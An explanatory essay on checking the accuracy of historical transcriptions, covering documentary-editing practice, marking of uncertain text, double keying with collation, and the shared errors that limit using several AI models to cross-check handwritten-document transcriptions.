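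A project should also record every correction from the start, with the date and the name of the person who made it. If an editor later finds that one transcriber confused a clerk's 3s and 8s, the editor can use this record to find the other pages that need rechecking.

### The Taylor-Fillmore routine

The Taylor-Fillmore project has two editors, including the director, and some student interns. A student or an editor types out each letter and then proofreads the transcription against the manuscript. An editor who did not transcribe it proofreads it again, and then the other editor does the same. The director settles any remaining doubts and disagreements. If a word is unclear in the scan, one of the editors may travel to the archive to see the original. By the end, at least two people have examined each manuscript a total of at least four times.

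This gives more protection when a student transcribes the letter, because three people then read it. An editor who transcribes a letter also does the first and last proofreading, so the same person does three of the four examinations and proofreads having already decided what the letter says. Each proofreader also seems to work alone rather than reading aloud with a partner, so even the fresh reader may see the transcriber's version while checking the letter.

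In 2026 the director concluded that Gemini 3 Pro could produce the first draft and nothing more. The project had never relied on a single person's reading, even that of an experienced scholar with a doctorate, so it would not rely on a single AI's. It would keep all the human proofreadings. The director sees AI as a source of one more reading and does not expect it to speed up the work. The project also aims for students to keep learning to read old handwriting.

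Editors have accepted first-draft transcriptions from outsiders before. *A Guide to Documentary Editing* reports that in the 1990s, some projects publishing the papers of the American founders sent photocopies and detailed instructions to off-site typists, who had no further direct contact with the editors. The editors were pleasantly surprised by the quality of the transcriptions, but still checked all of them.

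An AI draft may not add the extra check the director hopes for, though. A transcriber who corrects Gemini's draft starts from Gemini's readings instead of deciding on every word unaided, so the number of human examinations falls from four to three. If the transcriber typed the letter from the manuscript first and only then looked at Gemini's version, the AI would provide an extra reading, but this would save no typing and could even add work. When the director asked Gemini about a word written on top of another, for example, its answer contradicted the director's correct reading.

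These methods are too slow for the collections for which overseers most need AI. Reingold (1983) estimated in *Reflections of an Unrepentant Editor* that about 50 American projects were preparing printed volumes, and that 12 to 15 volumes appeared each year. If each volume had 600 pages, that was at most 9,000 pages a year. At this rate, the three million pages of the Uruguayan archive would take more than three centuries. Editors spent much of their time writing footnotes and hunting for documents, so checking the text alone would be quicker, but even at ten times the speed it would take over thirty years. Volunteers can do some of the work, and the US National Archives had recruited thousands to type up its documents by early 2025.

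*The Future is already here*, an article on AI in scholarly editing, argues for handwriting recognition because it could open up archives that only trained readers could use before, and only in person, but it still holds human editors responsible for accuracy. For pages that would otherwise stay unread, a transcription with known faults is often better than none, and the Taylor-Fillmore director agrees that Gemini's transcriptions are good enough for many uses. But readers can't expect a searchable archive to be as reliable as a documentary edition, so the overseer has to tell them which one they are getting.

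### Marking doubtful, missing and supplied text

Editors also need to show readers where a text is uncertain. The simplest systems use ordinary words and brackets. Under the University of Rochester's *Transcription Guidelines*, a doubtful word goes in square brackets with a question mark, and "[illegible]" or "[obliterated]" stands for text the transcriber could not supply.

Editors of ancient inscriptions and papyri draw finer distinctions. The Leiden Conventions, in use since 1935 and summarised in Saxa Loquuntur's *Epigraphic sigla*, include separate marks for unclear letters, lost letters and letters that the editor has restored. An abbreviation that the editor spells out has its own mark as well, so "Thos" becomes "Tho(ma)s". Applied to the mason's payment, the conventions give:

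| State of the first figure | Leiden form | What a user of the data needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Partly blotted, but the editor reads a 3 | 3̣ 10 0 | The 3 is uncertain |
| Completely blotted | [.] 10 0 | One character is missing |
| Completely blotted, and the editor works it out from the clerk's total | [3] 10 0 | The 3 comes from the total, not from the entry |

The last row matters for checking because once the editor has taken the 3 from the total, the column is bound to add up, and the total is no longer independent evidence for the entry.

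The same mark can mean different things in different editions. In the Garvey Papers, an edition of documents about the Black nationalist leader Marcus Garvey, square brackets at the head of a document enclose a place or date that the original lacks. The editors use ordinary type when they are certain of it and italics when they are not. If someone copies those dates into a spreadsheet that drops the italics, the conjectured dates will look certain. Thebarum Fabula's *Editorial Diacritic Marks* describes a safer system for digital editions, in which editors attach a label such as "unclear", "gap" or "supplied" to the text itself and the brackets appear only when someone displays it.

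An AI system can attach such labels too, but it may not always do so when it should. Several models in the Uruguayan study invented words instead. An editor can reasonably assume that a page without labels was legible if a careful human transcribed it, but not if an AI system did.

### The dispute over silent changes

Many American historical editions also contained unmarked changes. Their editors used expanded transcription, a method that regularised old forms and punctuation under general guidelines and reproduced only some details of the original. Literary editors of the same period altered texts just as readily, but they had to list most of their changes somewhere in the volume, even if hundreds of pages away.

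In January 1978 G. Thomas Tanselle, a textual scholar with long ties to the literary editions, criticised the historical editors in the journal *Studies in Bibliography*. According to *A Guide to Documentary Editing*, he complained that their statements of method were often vague and sometimes contradictory, so readers could not tell what the editors had done to the text. He also argued that their heavy correction was a disservice to the documents and their readers, who needed a more literal text. The historian John Simon wrote that some editors reacted "as if the Japanese had again struck Pearl Harbor", but he thought the article might prove the field's greatest advance since Boyd's first volume. Other editors were privately relieved, because advisory committees had imposed heavy correction on them.

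Robert Taylor, editor of the Adams Papers, debated the matter with Tanselle at a meeting in 1980. Taylor conceded that a historical editor's real sin was announcing a rule and then not following it, but he thought it impractical to record every detail of a manuscript in print.

Reingold, who edited the papers of the physicist Joseph Henry, was less apologetic. He argued that nobody can turn handwriting into print without changing something, so editors should stay as close to the original as printing allows, state every change they make routinely, and add a footnote wherever a detail might affect the meaning. His own edition kept raised letters but dropped intrusive dashes, and the inconsistency didn't trouble him. He had also lightly modernised documents for undergraduates, who he thought didn't need a perfectly literal text. He thought the rare scholar who did need one should go to the manuscript.

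Some historical editors already favored literal transcription. Link (1979), in *Verbatim et Literatim*, explained why the Woodrow Wilson edition printed documents exactly as they were, with few exceptions. Silently correcting errors would have removed evidence about Wilson. He typed badly when he was agitated, so his typing errors reflect his state of mind. Link also inferred from the stenographer's mistakes left in Wilson's letters that Wilson had not read the letters before signing them.

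*A Guide to Documentary Editing* reports that the same edition's staff compared some of Wilson's carbon copies with the letters he sent, and found that he had corrected the letters but not the carbons. A mistake on a carbon copy therefore doesn't show that Wilson failed to read the letter. Literal transcription preserves evidence only about the copy the editor used.

Reingold was right that some silent judgment is unavoidable. Kline and Perdue make the same point with the example of an experienced editor who reads a slightly wavy line as an "n" rather than an "m", often without noticing there was a choice. But Taylor's practical objection has weakened because computer typesetting made small details much cheaper to print. The Jefferson, Franklin and Adams editions have all reversed earlier decisions to standardise such details.

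Silent normalization by AI is harder to defend than the practice Tanselle criticised, because nobody can state the rule the model follows. An editor who expands "Thos" to "Thomas" throughout can explain this in the introduction. Qwen 3.6 corrected one typing mistake in the Uruguayan records but not another, and no editor could tell readers what it would do with the next. An overseer who instructs a model to copy exactly, and then publishes the result as an exact copy, may be committing Taylor's sin without knowing it. A collection with a million old spellings and capitals would contain about 10,000 unmarked changes if a model preserved 99% of them, as Gemini 3 Pro did on the fur-trade pages.

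Reingold's advice to consult the manuscript is easier to follow today if the archive publishes each page image beside its transcription. But a reader who sees a correctly spelled word has no particular reason to check it against the image.

Overseers can control part of the problem by separating transcription from normalisation. They can ask for a literal transcription, keep it, and then produce a normalised version from it. A computer comparison of the two files will list every change made during normalisation, but it will miss any spelling the model modernised while first transcribing the page. To find those changes, someone still has to check the transcription against the image.

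### Which rules carry over to machine readers

The record-keeping rules are easy to apply to AI transcription. Software can attach a provenance record to every line, listing the image it came from, the model and version that read it, and any person who has checked or changed it. If a model version misreads a certain clerk's figures, the overseer can then find every page that version read. The duty to disclose what nobody has checked also applies. Documentary editors say when they have worked from copies, and an archive can just as easily say when no person has compared a transcription with its image.

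Late proofreading has a counterpart in AI transcription that takes fairly little work. A model that handles each page as a separate request doesn't get better at reading a clerk's hand by page 5,000, but the people running it may. Kline and Perdue advise editors to keep a profile of each frequent writer's habits. An overseer could add such a profile to the model's instructions and rerun the early pages. The profile might help in the way that the note about a locksmith's workshop improved Gemini's reading of the Yiddish letter. Someone would then have to check the places where the two runs differ, in case the profile caused new errors.

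The rules that protect against a plausible misreading still take a lot of expert time to follow. Someone has to read the page without first seeing the machine's text, and only a few dozen people can do this for the medieval English court rolls. The tape-recorder method could save some of their time: an expert would read selected pages aloud, and someone who cannot read the hand would compare the recording with the machine's transcription. Experts are also needed to check original documents and settle disputed words, so no large archive can check more than a small share of its pages this way. For the remaining pages, the overseer can say exactly how the text was produced but cannot vouch for each word as a documentary editor would.

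## What do double keying and collation catch, and what do they miss?

In double keying, two people transcribe the same page without seeing each other's work. Collation then finds every place where their versions differ, and a third reader, the arbitrator, checks the image to settle each one. The arbitrator looks only at the words on which the two readers disagreed, whereas a documentary editor proofreading a transcription has to look hard at every word.

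Haaf, Wiegand and Geyken report in *Measuring the Correctness of Double-Keying* that typing companies that use double keying usually advertise that 99.95% to 99.98% of characters are correct. The method's weak point is that if both keyers misread a word in the same way, their versions match and nobody looks at the word again.

### From two transcriptions to one

Suppose two keyers work on the invented estate ledger. The first types "Thos Weller mason 3 10 0". The second misses the abbreviated first name, misreads the blotted 3 as an 8, and types "Weller mason 8 10 0". A program that compared the versions position by position would report six differences in six words, because the missing "Thos" moves every later word one place to the left.

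The program therefore has to align the versions first. It looks for the pairing of words that needs the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions, the same three corrections that the character error rate counts. This smallest number of corrections is the edit distance, and a program can find it by filling in a grid. For the first four words of the line, the grid looks like this:

| | (start) | Weller | mason | 8 |
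|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Thos | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Weller | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| mason | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Each cell gives the fewest corrections that turn the words down the side, as far as that row, into the words along the top, as far as that column. The program works out the cell in row i and column j from its neighbours:

D(i, j) = the smallest of D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, and D(i−1, j−1) + c

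The first option deletes a word and the second inserts one. The third pairs the two words, and c is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For example, the words match where the "mason" row meets the "mason" column, so the program copies the 1 from the cell diagonally above.

The bottom right-hand cell gives an edit distance of 2. Retracing the route to that cell shows how the words align. "Thos" has no counterpart, the 3 is paired with the 8, and "Weller", "mason", "10" and "0" all match, so the arbitrator has two places to check.

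*Quality Control for Crowdsourced Transcription* (Brumfield, 2012) explains that most projects that use double keying apply it to records with separate fields, such as census entries and ships' logs. The fields keep the two versions largely aligned, so one keyer's surname entry can be compared directly with the other's. Long letters are harder to collate. Unless both keyers follow the same strict rules, two good transcriptions of a letter may differ in dozens of commas and capitals, which make the few important differences hard to find.

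Projects also differ in who arbitrates. Some use experts. FamilySearch, a genealogical organisation whose volunteers index historical records, promoted volunteers to arbitrator once they had a long record of transcriptions that matched the other keyer's or won at arbitration. The Missouri State Archives tries a third volunteer first, according to FromThePage, a platform for volunteer transcription. If the third version matches either of the first two, it goes into the database, and staff see only cases where all three differ. *Experiment zu double keying*, by the German genealogical society CompGen, went further and tried a system that asks for new transcriptions of an entry until a majority agrees.

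Having a third volunteer settle disagreements costs less than using an expert but lets more errors through. Suppose a smudged word leads 30% of readers to the same wrong reading and the rest read it correctly. The first two keyers both get it wrong 9% of the time. They disagree 42% of the time, and the third volunteer sides with the wrong reading in 30% of those cases, which adds 12.6%. The wrong word therefore gets into the database 21.6% of the time, compared with 9% if an expert settles the disagreements correctly.

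### Why independence matters more than skill

Suppose two keyers each get 1% of words wrong, and their errors are independent, so knowing where one went wrong doesn't help predict where the other did. In 100,000 words, each keyer makes 1,000 errors, and both get the same word wrong in 10 places (1% of 1%). They will usually make different errors in those places, which collation will find. If they make the same error a fifth of the time, collation misses 2 words.

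Escaped errors = words × first keyer's error rate × second keyer's error rate × share of double errors that coincide

Now suppose that both keyers also misread one word in 500 in the same way, perhaps because the clerk's "n" looks like a "u". That adds 200 errors, and collation catches none of them.

| Errors by each keyer | Differences to arbitrate, per 100,000 words | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
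| 1%, independent | about 2,000 | 2 |
| 10%, independent | about 18,800 | 200 |
| 1%, independent, plus 1 word in 500 that misleads both | about 2,000 | about 200 |

The careful keyers in the last row leave as many errors as the independent keyers in the middle row, who are ten times as careless. Halving the careful keyers' independent errors would leave only one or two fewer wrong words in 100,000. Skill helps if it makes a keyer less likely to misread the misleading words, as familiarity with a clerk's handwriting might.

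The first and last rows should worry an overseer most because they have almost the same number of differences. A short list of disagreements is therefore no evidence that shared errors are rare.

Keeping two keyers apart prevents them from copying each other, but they can still make the same errors because they read the same ink. If a collection contains 800 smudged words, and half of all readers would misread each one in the same way, two keyers will agree on the wrong reading for about 200 of them.

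All of these rates are illustrative, and 1% may be optimistic for handwriting. Humphries and colleagues found little research on how often non-experts make transcription errors. Studies of people transcribing medical records found errors in around 10% of words.

Arbitrators also make mistakes. In the first row of the table, an arbitrator who settled 2% of the differences wrongly would leave about 40 errors, twenty times as many as collation missed. Arbitrators also get the hardest words. In a discussion published as *On Improving Error & Quality in Crowdsourced Transcription* (Bastida, 2022), a member of the Missouri project reported that volunteers' accuracy scores fall sharply when they move to the third transcription.

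*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to pairs of AI models reading a French medical directory. If the two models' errors are independent, multiplying their error rates of 8.7% and 4.4% gives an upper limit of about 0.4% on undetected errors, or one in 250 values. Yi then ran two pairs of models on a page of about 380 values, gave each pair a human arbitrator, and had a reviewer settle whatever still differed. Multiplying all four models' error rates predicts about 0.014 errors for the whole page, but two remained. The formula doesn't account for shared errors beyond chance or for mistakes by the people settling the differences, one of whom had accidentally left a whole entry blank. One page is too little to test a prediction this small, but the result is a good reason not to present the product of several error rates as a measured rate.

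### What double keying left in 7,208 printed pages

Haaf and colleagues measured the accuracy of double keying in the Deutsches Textarchiv (German Text Archive), a collection of German books. They knew of no earlier research on the subject. Non-native speakers had double-keyed most of the collection. Between August 2011 and January 2012, 22 proofreaders compared 7,208 pages from 170 books, containing 9.9 million characters, with the page images.

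They found 830 transcription errors, or about one every nine pages. Some errors affected more than one character. Correcting them all took 91 character changes per million characters, an accuracy of 99.9909%, which is better than the companies advertise. Older books had more errors:

| Date of publication | Accuracy | Corrections per million characters |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1799 | 99.9719% | 281 |
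| 1800–1819 | 99.9858% | 142 |
| 1820–1839 | 99.9943% | 57 |
| 1840–1859 | 99.9976% | 24 |
| 1860–1879 | 99.9975% | 25 |
| 1880–1899 | 99.9966% | 34 |

The error rate in the oldest group is about twelve times that of the best one. Haaf and colleagues suggest that the older books are in worse condition and have more ornate type. The typeface itself made hardly any difference, though, with accuracy of 99.9906% for Fraktur, the old German black-letter type, and 99.9918% for roman type. Of the study's 24 groups, divided by period, genre and typeface, only fiction printed in Fraktur before 1800 fell below the accuracy that the typing companies guarantee.

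Many of the surviving errors involved a few pairs of similar letters: "f" and the long "s" (ſ), "u" and "n", "b" and "h", "r" and "t", "V" and "B", and "l" and "i". Typists turned *Abscheu* (disgust) into "Abschen", which isn't a word, but they also turned *geben* (give) into *gehen* (go), which a spelling checker would accept. An error could survive because both typists made it or because the person reconciling the two versions chose the wrong one. The study does not separate these causes, but one would expect two typists to misread similar letters in the same way.

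The project found a simple way to look for some of these errors. German words almost never contain "cb", so a search for that pair of letters turns up mistakes such as "päbstlicben" for *päbstlichen* (papal). A person still has to check each result against the page, because the printer may have made the mistake. The search also misses errors that don't produce "cb", such as *gehen* for *geben*.

The study counts only the errors that proofreaders noticed while reading with the finished transcription in front of them. If they noticed 80% of the errors, the true figure would be about 114 errors per million characters. If they noticed only half, it would be 182, an accuracy of about 99.98%, which is still in line with the advertised rates. The conclusion that double keying works well for print is therefore fairly safe. It is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from the second typist, since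 the study did not measure one typist's accuracy alone. The study also provides little evidence about handwriting, where a letter's shape can change from one line to the next.

### Two transcriptions of the same census

The genealogical companies Ancestry.com and FamilySearch each transcribed the handwritten 1940 US census. Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues (2019) compared the results in *Automated Linking of Historical Data*. They knew the page and line of every entry, so they could be sure they were comparing two readings of the same person's record. They looked separately at people born in Iowa, North Carolina, Ohio, England and Italy.

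Depending on the group, the two transcriptions had different first names for 7% to 14% of people and different last names for 17% to 32%. Even a one-letter difference counted. The transcriptions differed more often for people born in Italy, probably because many of the transcribers were English speakers. Ages differed in at most 2% of cases.

Dahl and colleagues give a formula for what such figures imply in the simplest case, where errors are independent and never coincide:

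Agreement = (1 − first error rate) × (1 − second error rate)

If two equally accurate transcriptions agree on 83% of last names, each has about 9% of them wrong. If they agree on 68%, each has about 18% wrong. The true error rates would be higher if the transcriptions share errors, because shared errors count as agreement. But the two companies may have followed different rules, in which case some of the differences are not errors.

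The close agreement on ages is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy than the same agreement on surnames would be. A long surname can be misread in many ways, while two people who misread a blotted 3 will probably both choose 8. For digits, the share of double errors that coincide is probably much higher than the assumed one-fifth.

Disagreement also depends on which entries people look at. *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data* (Pedersen, Johansen and colleagues, 2023) describes a project that used machine learning to read 2.3 million handwritten occupation codes from the Norwegian census of 1950. Staff reviewed the 90,000 codes for which the software's confidence was lowest. When several reviewers independently looked at 9,000 images, they agreed on 86.43% and disagreed on 8.96%. The images probably came from this difficult group, and if so,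 these rates can't be applied to the whole census. They do show that a second reader is useful on difficult entries, because a single reviewer's decision would have hidden the disagreement.

### Which mistakes two people repeat

Brumfield wanted to know whether modern transcribers make the same kinds of mistakes as medieval scribes. The Missouri State Archives supplied volunteers' independent transcriptions of death certificates from 1970. Brumfield took a thousand errors from the places where the versions differed and sorted them into categories that textual scholars had developed for copies of works such as the Bible and Homer. Bastida's published discussion includes examples of each kind. The last column below is inferred from how each error arises, because the volunteers' work does not show it directly.

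| Kind of error | Example | Would a second keyer repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Typing slip | "Hul" for "Hull" | seldom |
| Right hand one key too far left | "Nekvub Hewek" for "Melvin Jewel" | almost never |
| Wandering attention | "lemons" for "Lemmons" | occasionally |
| Eye skipping to another part of the form | "Barton", from the county, for the surname "Bartlow" | occasionally, because both use the same form |
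| Misreading | "Welcenia" for "Helcenia" | often, if the letter is ambiguous |
| Correcting to a commoner form | "Annette" for "Annettie" | often |

Double keying catches the first two kinds of error very well, and these have nothing to do with what is on the page. It is least reliable for the last two, which vision-language models also tend to make. A keyer who expects "Annette" and a model that assigns a higher probability to "Annette" can produce the same wrong name.

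Brumfield had expected most of the errors to be overcorrections, and was pleased to find that these were no more common than problems such as eye skip. But the sample came from places where two transcriptions disagreed, so it left out every certificate on which both volunteers had typed "Annette". Any count based on collation will underestimate the kinds of error that people tend to share.

An accident at Notes from Nature, a project in which volunteers transcribe museum specimen labels, provided a better view of shared errors. A fault replaced thousands of images with copies of one plant label, which volunteers then transcribed 2,820 times. Austin Mast, a biologist on the project, said in the same discussion that some errors were much more common than others. Volunteers rarely misspelled *Sedum*, the first part of the plant's name, but often misspelled *integrifolium*, the longer and less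 familiar part.

The spread of the errors matters as well as their number. The chance that two people make the same mistake is the sum of the squares of the chances of each particular mistake. Suppose 10% of volunteers misspell a name. If they divide evenly among ten misspellings, two volunteers will agree on a misspelling 0.1% of the time. If 8% of volunteers choose one misspelling and 1% choose each of two others, two volunteers will agree on a misspelling 0.66% of the time. The volunteers are equally accurate in both cases, but more than six times as many errors go undetected in the second.

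Adding more keyers does not solve this problem. Old Weather, a project to transcribe ships' logs, originally had ten volunteers enter the same information and took the majority reading. Brumfield reports that it cut the number to three after finding no difference in quality. Mast's project also went from ten to three. Three readers are probably enough to outvote most random slips. If more than half of all readers would misread a word in the same way, adding readers makes the wrong reading more likely to win.

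### When two witnesses count as one

Textual critics dealt with shared errors long before anyone keyed records into a database. To decide how much weight to give to witnesses (surviving copies of a work) that agree, they follow the rule that agreement in error points to a common source. If two manuscripts leave out the same line or contain the same odd blunder, one scribe probably copied the other or both used an earlier copy that already had the mistake. Agreement on a correct reading is not evidence of such a connection, because two unrelated scribes could each have preserved what the author wrote.

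Once critics establish that one manuscript was copied from another surviving one, they stop counting it as a separate witness. The same applies to transcriptions. Suppose two of three keyers give the payment in the Weller entry as £8 10s. If one of them typed from the page and the other copied the first, their versions count as a single reading, and the evidence is split one to one.

The rule works only for errors that two people would be unlikely to make separately. If two keyers both type "Abschen" for *Abscheu*, they may have misread the same ambiguous letter. If both type "Nekvub Hewek", one of them almost certainly copied the other. An overseer who suspects that keyers are sharing work could check a sample of matching entries against the images for strange shared mistakes. These mistakes won't appear in the list of differences, which leaves out everything the keyers agree on.

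Double keying can miss errors when both keyers work from the same poor scan, because a stroke missing from the scan is missing for both of them. For Dahl and colleagues' physicians' register, two data entry workers independently typed every record and a third person reconciled the versions. All three worked from poorer scans than the ones the researchers later gave to the AI systems. Some pages or columns were illegible, and the researchers had to leave roughly 10% to 16% of pages out of the comparison. Software methods can share a source too. Three of the researchers' five methods used text from the same recognition program, so they treat agreement among those three as weaker evidence than agreement among independent readings. AI models that learned from similar material may also share errors.

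Instructions can also lead both typists to make the same error. Fraktur usually had one capital letter for both "I" and "J", so the Deutsches Textarchiv told its typists to transcribe it as "J" before a vowel and "I" before a consonant. In one book the printer had set a "u" where an "n" belonged, so the rule produced a "J" where the word needed an "I". A second typist following the same instructions would have made the same choice. The project changed the rule after the study revealed such cases.

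Comparing two transcriptions also can't catch a mistake made by the person who wrote the page, because two accurate transcriptions will both contain it. When the Old Weather team mapped positions from Royal Navy logs, some ships appeared to jump from the Indian Ocean to the Himalayas. The team suspected the volunteers who transcribed the logs, but the officer of the watch had written the wrong direction.

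### A second transcription or a review?

Double keying needs two full transcriptions and an arbitrator's time, and arbitration can become a bottleneck. FamilySearch's *The Key to Unlocking Their Stories*, an appeal for volunteers, says that in most cases the two indexers differed somewhere in a batch of records. Nearly four million images were waiting for an arbitrator, and FamilySearch could not publish the roughly ten million names in them.

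Instead of double keying, one person can transcribe the record and another can review it. Hansen, Schone and colleagues (2013), in *Quality control mechanisms for crowdsourcing*, compared the two methods in a field experiment at FamilySearch. Review took significantly less time, but double keying with arbitration was more accurate for some fields.

This is roughly what we would expect from the rule about witnesses. A reviewer starts from the first keyer's version, so the reviewed transcription is a corrected copy, not a second witness. If the reviewer accepts a plausible mistake, no other reading exists to expose it. Review can still be the better choice when time is short, because someone searching for an ancestor can't use an image that is still waiting for arbitration. FamilySearch's *Get Involved* page now asks volunteers to review existing transcriptions, sometimes one name at a time.

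An overseer can check some fields more closely than others. For the estate ledger, two people could independently key the names and sums, since the ranking of craftsmen depends on them, while one person reviewed the rest. An AI transcription could also replace one of the two keyers, which would halve the typing, as long as the other keyer finished before seeing it.

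## Can a second AI model replace the second human reader?

If an AI model replaces only one of the two keyers, a person still has to type every page, but if models replace both, people only have to settle the differences between the transcriptions. In a 2026 test on handwritten English, comparing one model's transcription with those of two other models revealed about three-quarters of the first model's errors. The comparison missed the rest because all three models had made the same mistakes.

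An overseer can arrange the extra reading in three ways: one model corrects another's transcription, several models read the page separately and a program compares the results, or one model reads the same page several times. The second way is the closest to double keying, because a corrector starts from another model's text and repeated readings all come from the same model.

### Correcting another model's text

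In *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, Humphries describes giving another model the best available transcription and the page images, and asking it for corrections. This worked well with older models such as Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o, which caught the obvious errors and left most of the text alone. Recent models introduce about as many errors as they remove, so the error rate barely changes or, more often, rises.

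We should expect this as first drafts improve. Suppose a corrector fixes half of the wrong words in a draft and introduces errors into 1% of the right ones. In a 10,000-word draft with 1,000 errors, it removes 500 errors and adds 90. If the draft has only 140 errors, it removes 70 and adds about 99.

Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, report much better results on printed sources. Four teams used language models to correct machine-read text from English, French and German newspapers and books of the seventeenth to twentieth centuries, without seeing the page images. The best system, from the National Library of France and the company Mistral AI, cut the character error rate from 2.26% to 0.50%. (The organisers divide by corrections plus correctly read characters, as OCR-D does.)

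The gain was much larger when the input was poor. For one set of German book pages, the organisers degraded the images before running the recognition software, and the best system reduced the error rate from 5.46% to 0.82%. On pages they had not degraded, the best system reduced it from 0.40% to 0.29%. The winning team had trained its model on historical documents and added a step that checked each correction for invented, missing or needlessly changed text. That step initially flagged 42% of the corrections, and retries reduced this to 6%.

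A simpler system from a Moroccan team improved many more passages than it harmed on the French texts, yet the overall error rate rose slightly, from 1.76% to 1.85%. It must have badly damaged a minority of passages. Spot checks could easily miss this damage, because an overseer who looked at ten corrected passages might see mostly improvements and approve the whole batch.

The competition measured how well people could search the text, so its scores ignore capitals and punctuation, and the reference transcriptions replace old letterforms such as the long "s". The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a corrected text preserves what is on the page. A corrector that cannot see the image also cannot repair "Thos Weller mason 8 10 0", because nothing in the line suggests that the 8 is wrong.

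If an overseer uses a corrector, it makes sense to compare its output with the original transcription and check each change against the image. The corrector will probably miss some errors, because it is given the first model's reading and may leave a plausible mistake unchanged, as a human reviewer might.

### Comparing separate readings

For the 2026 test, Humphries started with Gemini 3 Pro's transcription of the fifty fur-trade pages. Two other models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, read the same images. Software flagged every place where either of them differed from Gemini 3 Pro, for a person to check against the page. Counting each difference as one word, and leaving out errors in capitals and punctuation, the results were:

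| | Gemini 3 Pro wrong | Gemini 3 Pro right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one other model differs | 106 | 268 | 374 |
| All three models agree | 33 | 9,653 | 9,686 |
| Total | 139 | 9,921 | 10,060 |

The comparison caught 106 of the 139 errors (76%), but only 28% of its 374 flags marked real errors. In the other 268 cases, Gemini 3 Pro had read the word correctly and at least one of the other models had not.

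The many false alarms add little work. There were only about seven flags per page, and a reviewer can settle most of them in a few seconds using software Humphries has built, which highlights the doubtful word in both the transcription and the image. By looking at less than 4% of the words, the reviewer cuts the share of wrong words from one in 72 to about one in 300. The lower rate assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes. A reviewer who settled 5% of the flags wrongly would leave another 19 errors.

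About a third of the 33 shared errors are spellings that all three models modernised or corrected, such as the writer's "Mooss", which became "Moose". Another third are page numbers and words on damaged parts of the page, where the models mostly differ from the ground truth in how they show the damage, as "pow", "pow[er]" or "[illegible]". The remaining ten are three misread dates or numbers, two small insertions and five small deletions.

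Humphries considers these errors insignificant and found none that would change the meaning of a text. That judgment seems fair for someone reading the letters, but less so for someone compiling dates and quantities. At the same rate, transcripts of 50,000 pages would contain about 3,000 wrong dates and numbers that no model had flagged.

If the models' errors were independent, almost none would be shared. Even if each of the other two models misread 5% of words, both would go wrong on the same word as Gemini 3 Pro in only about 0.35 places (139 × 0.05 × 0.05), but there were 33 shared errors. Some of these come from different conventions for damaged text, but the modernised spellings alone are far more than chance would produce.

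Humphries chose models from different families, hoping they would have different blind spots. However, two of the three come from Google, and the totals don't separate the errors Claude exposed from those Gemini 3.5 Flash exposed. Yi avoided this problem with the French medical directories by pairing models from different companies, Claude with Qwen and Llama with Grok. When Yi applied the method to a larger sample, the models agreed on more than 85% of 13,595 values, so people had to check about 2,000 at most, although these pages were printed rather than handwritten.

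The fur-trade test is also small, with only 139 errors. Allowing for chance, the true catch rate for similar pages could be anywhere from about 68% to 83%, and the range is wider if errors cluster on difficult pages. All the pages are in English, and most are continuous prose. The test didn't measure how many of the 139 errors an ordinary human keyer would have exposed, although the people who prepared the ground truth evidently read "Mooss" correctly. The test is therefore good evidence that a second model is useful, but not that it is as good as a second person.

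### Why different models make the same mistakes

Most research on shared errors uses multiple-choice questions because they make it easy to see whether two models picked the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed two sets of answers, one from 349 models and one from 71. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the larger set and 60% in the smaller one. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

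Models from the same company tended to share more errors, as did models with the same underlying architecture. But choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. This could mislead an overseer who upgrades both models. Suppose the first model's errors fall from 139 to 70, but the share that the second model repeats rises from 24% to 47%. The list of flags gets shorter, which looks like progress, but 33 errors go unflagged,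 the same number as before.

Adding more models and taking a vote doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. Sending every disagreement to a person would preserve the correct answers that a vote discards, but that person would have a great many disagreements to settle.

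Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, is more optimistic about agreement between models, and gives a formula for where it fails. The "shared-error floor" is the proportion of questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer:

Floor = s^M × probability that all M models are wrong

Here M is the number of models, and s is the chance that a model that misreads a word gives the most tempting wrong answer. If s is 0.5, each extra model at least halves the floor. If s is 0.95, as it might be for "Moose", an extra model that also misreads the word will nearly always make the same mistake.

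Liu measured a floor of zero on two sets of competition mathematics problems, 3% on graduate-level science questions and 14.3% on a test with up to ten options per question. Liu attributes the 14.3% to the small number of options, which forces wrong answers to coincide. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem can be almost any number. Similarly, in transcription, a long surname can be misread in many more ways than a digit can. Agreement between models, like agreement between human keyers, is therefore weaker evidence for a sum than for a name.

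These are tests of knowledge and reasoning, so their exact rates do not apply to handwriting. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested reading directly in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* They altered about 5% of the characters in ordinary web texts and printed them as clean, legible pages, so a correct transcription had to keep the misspellings. When they scrambled the middle letters of English words, olmOCR-2, a vision-language model for documents, restored the normal spelling 59% of the time, and the small general model Qwen3.5-4B did so 27% of the time. The older recognition programs Tesseract and docTR never did.

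So two models that learned from ordinary English are likely to make some of the same "corrections", whichever company trained them. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in printed Ancient Greek and Arabic. When the researchers altered characters on the page, all five vision-language models departed more from the displayed text than either of the older systems.

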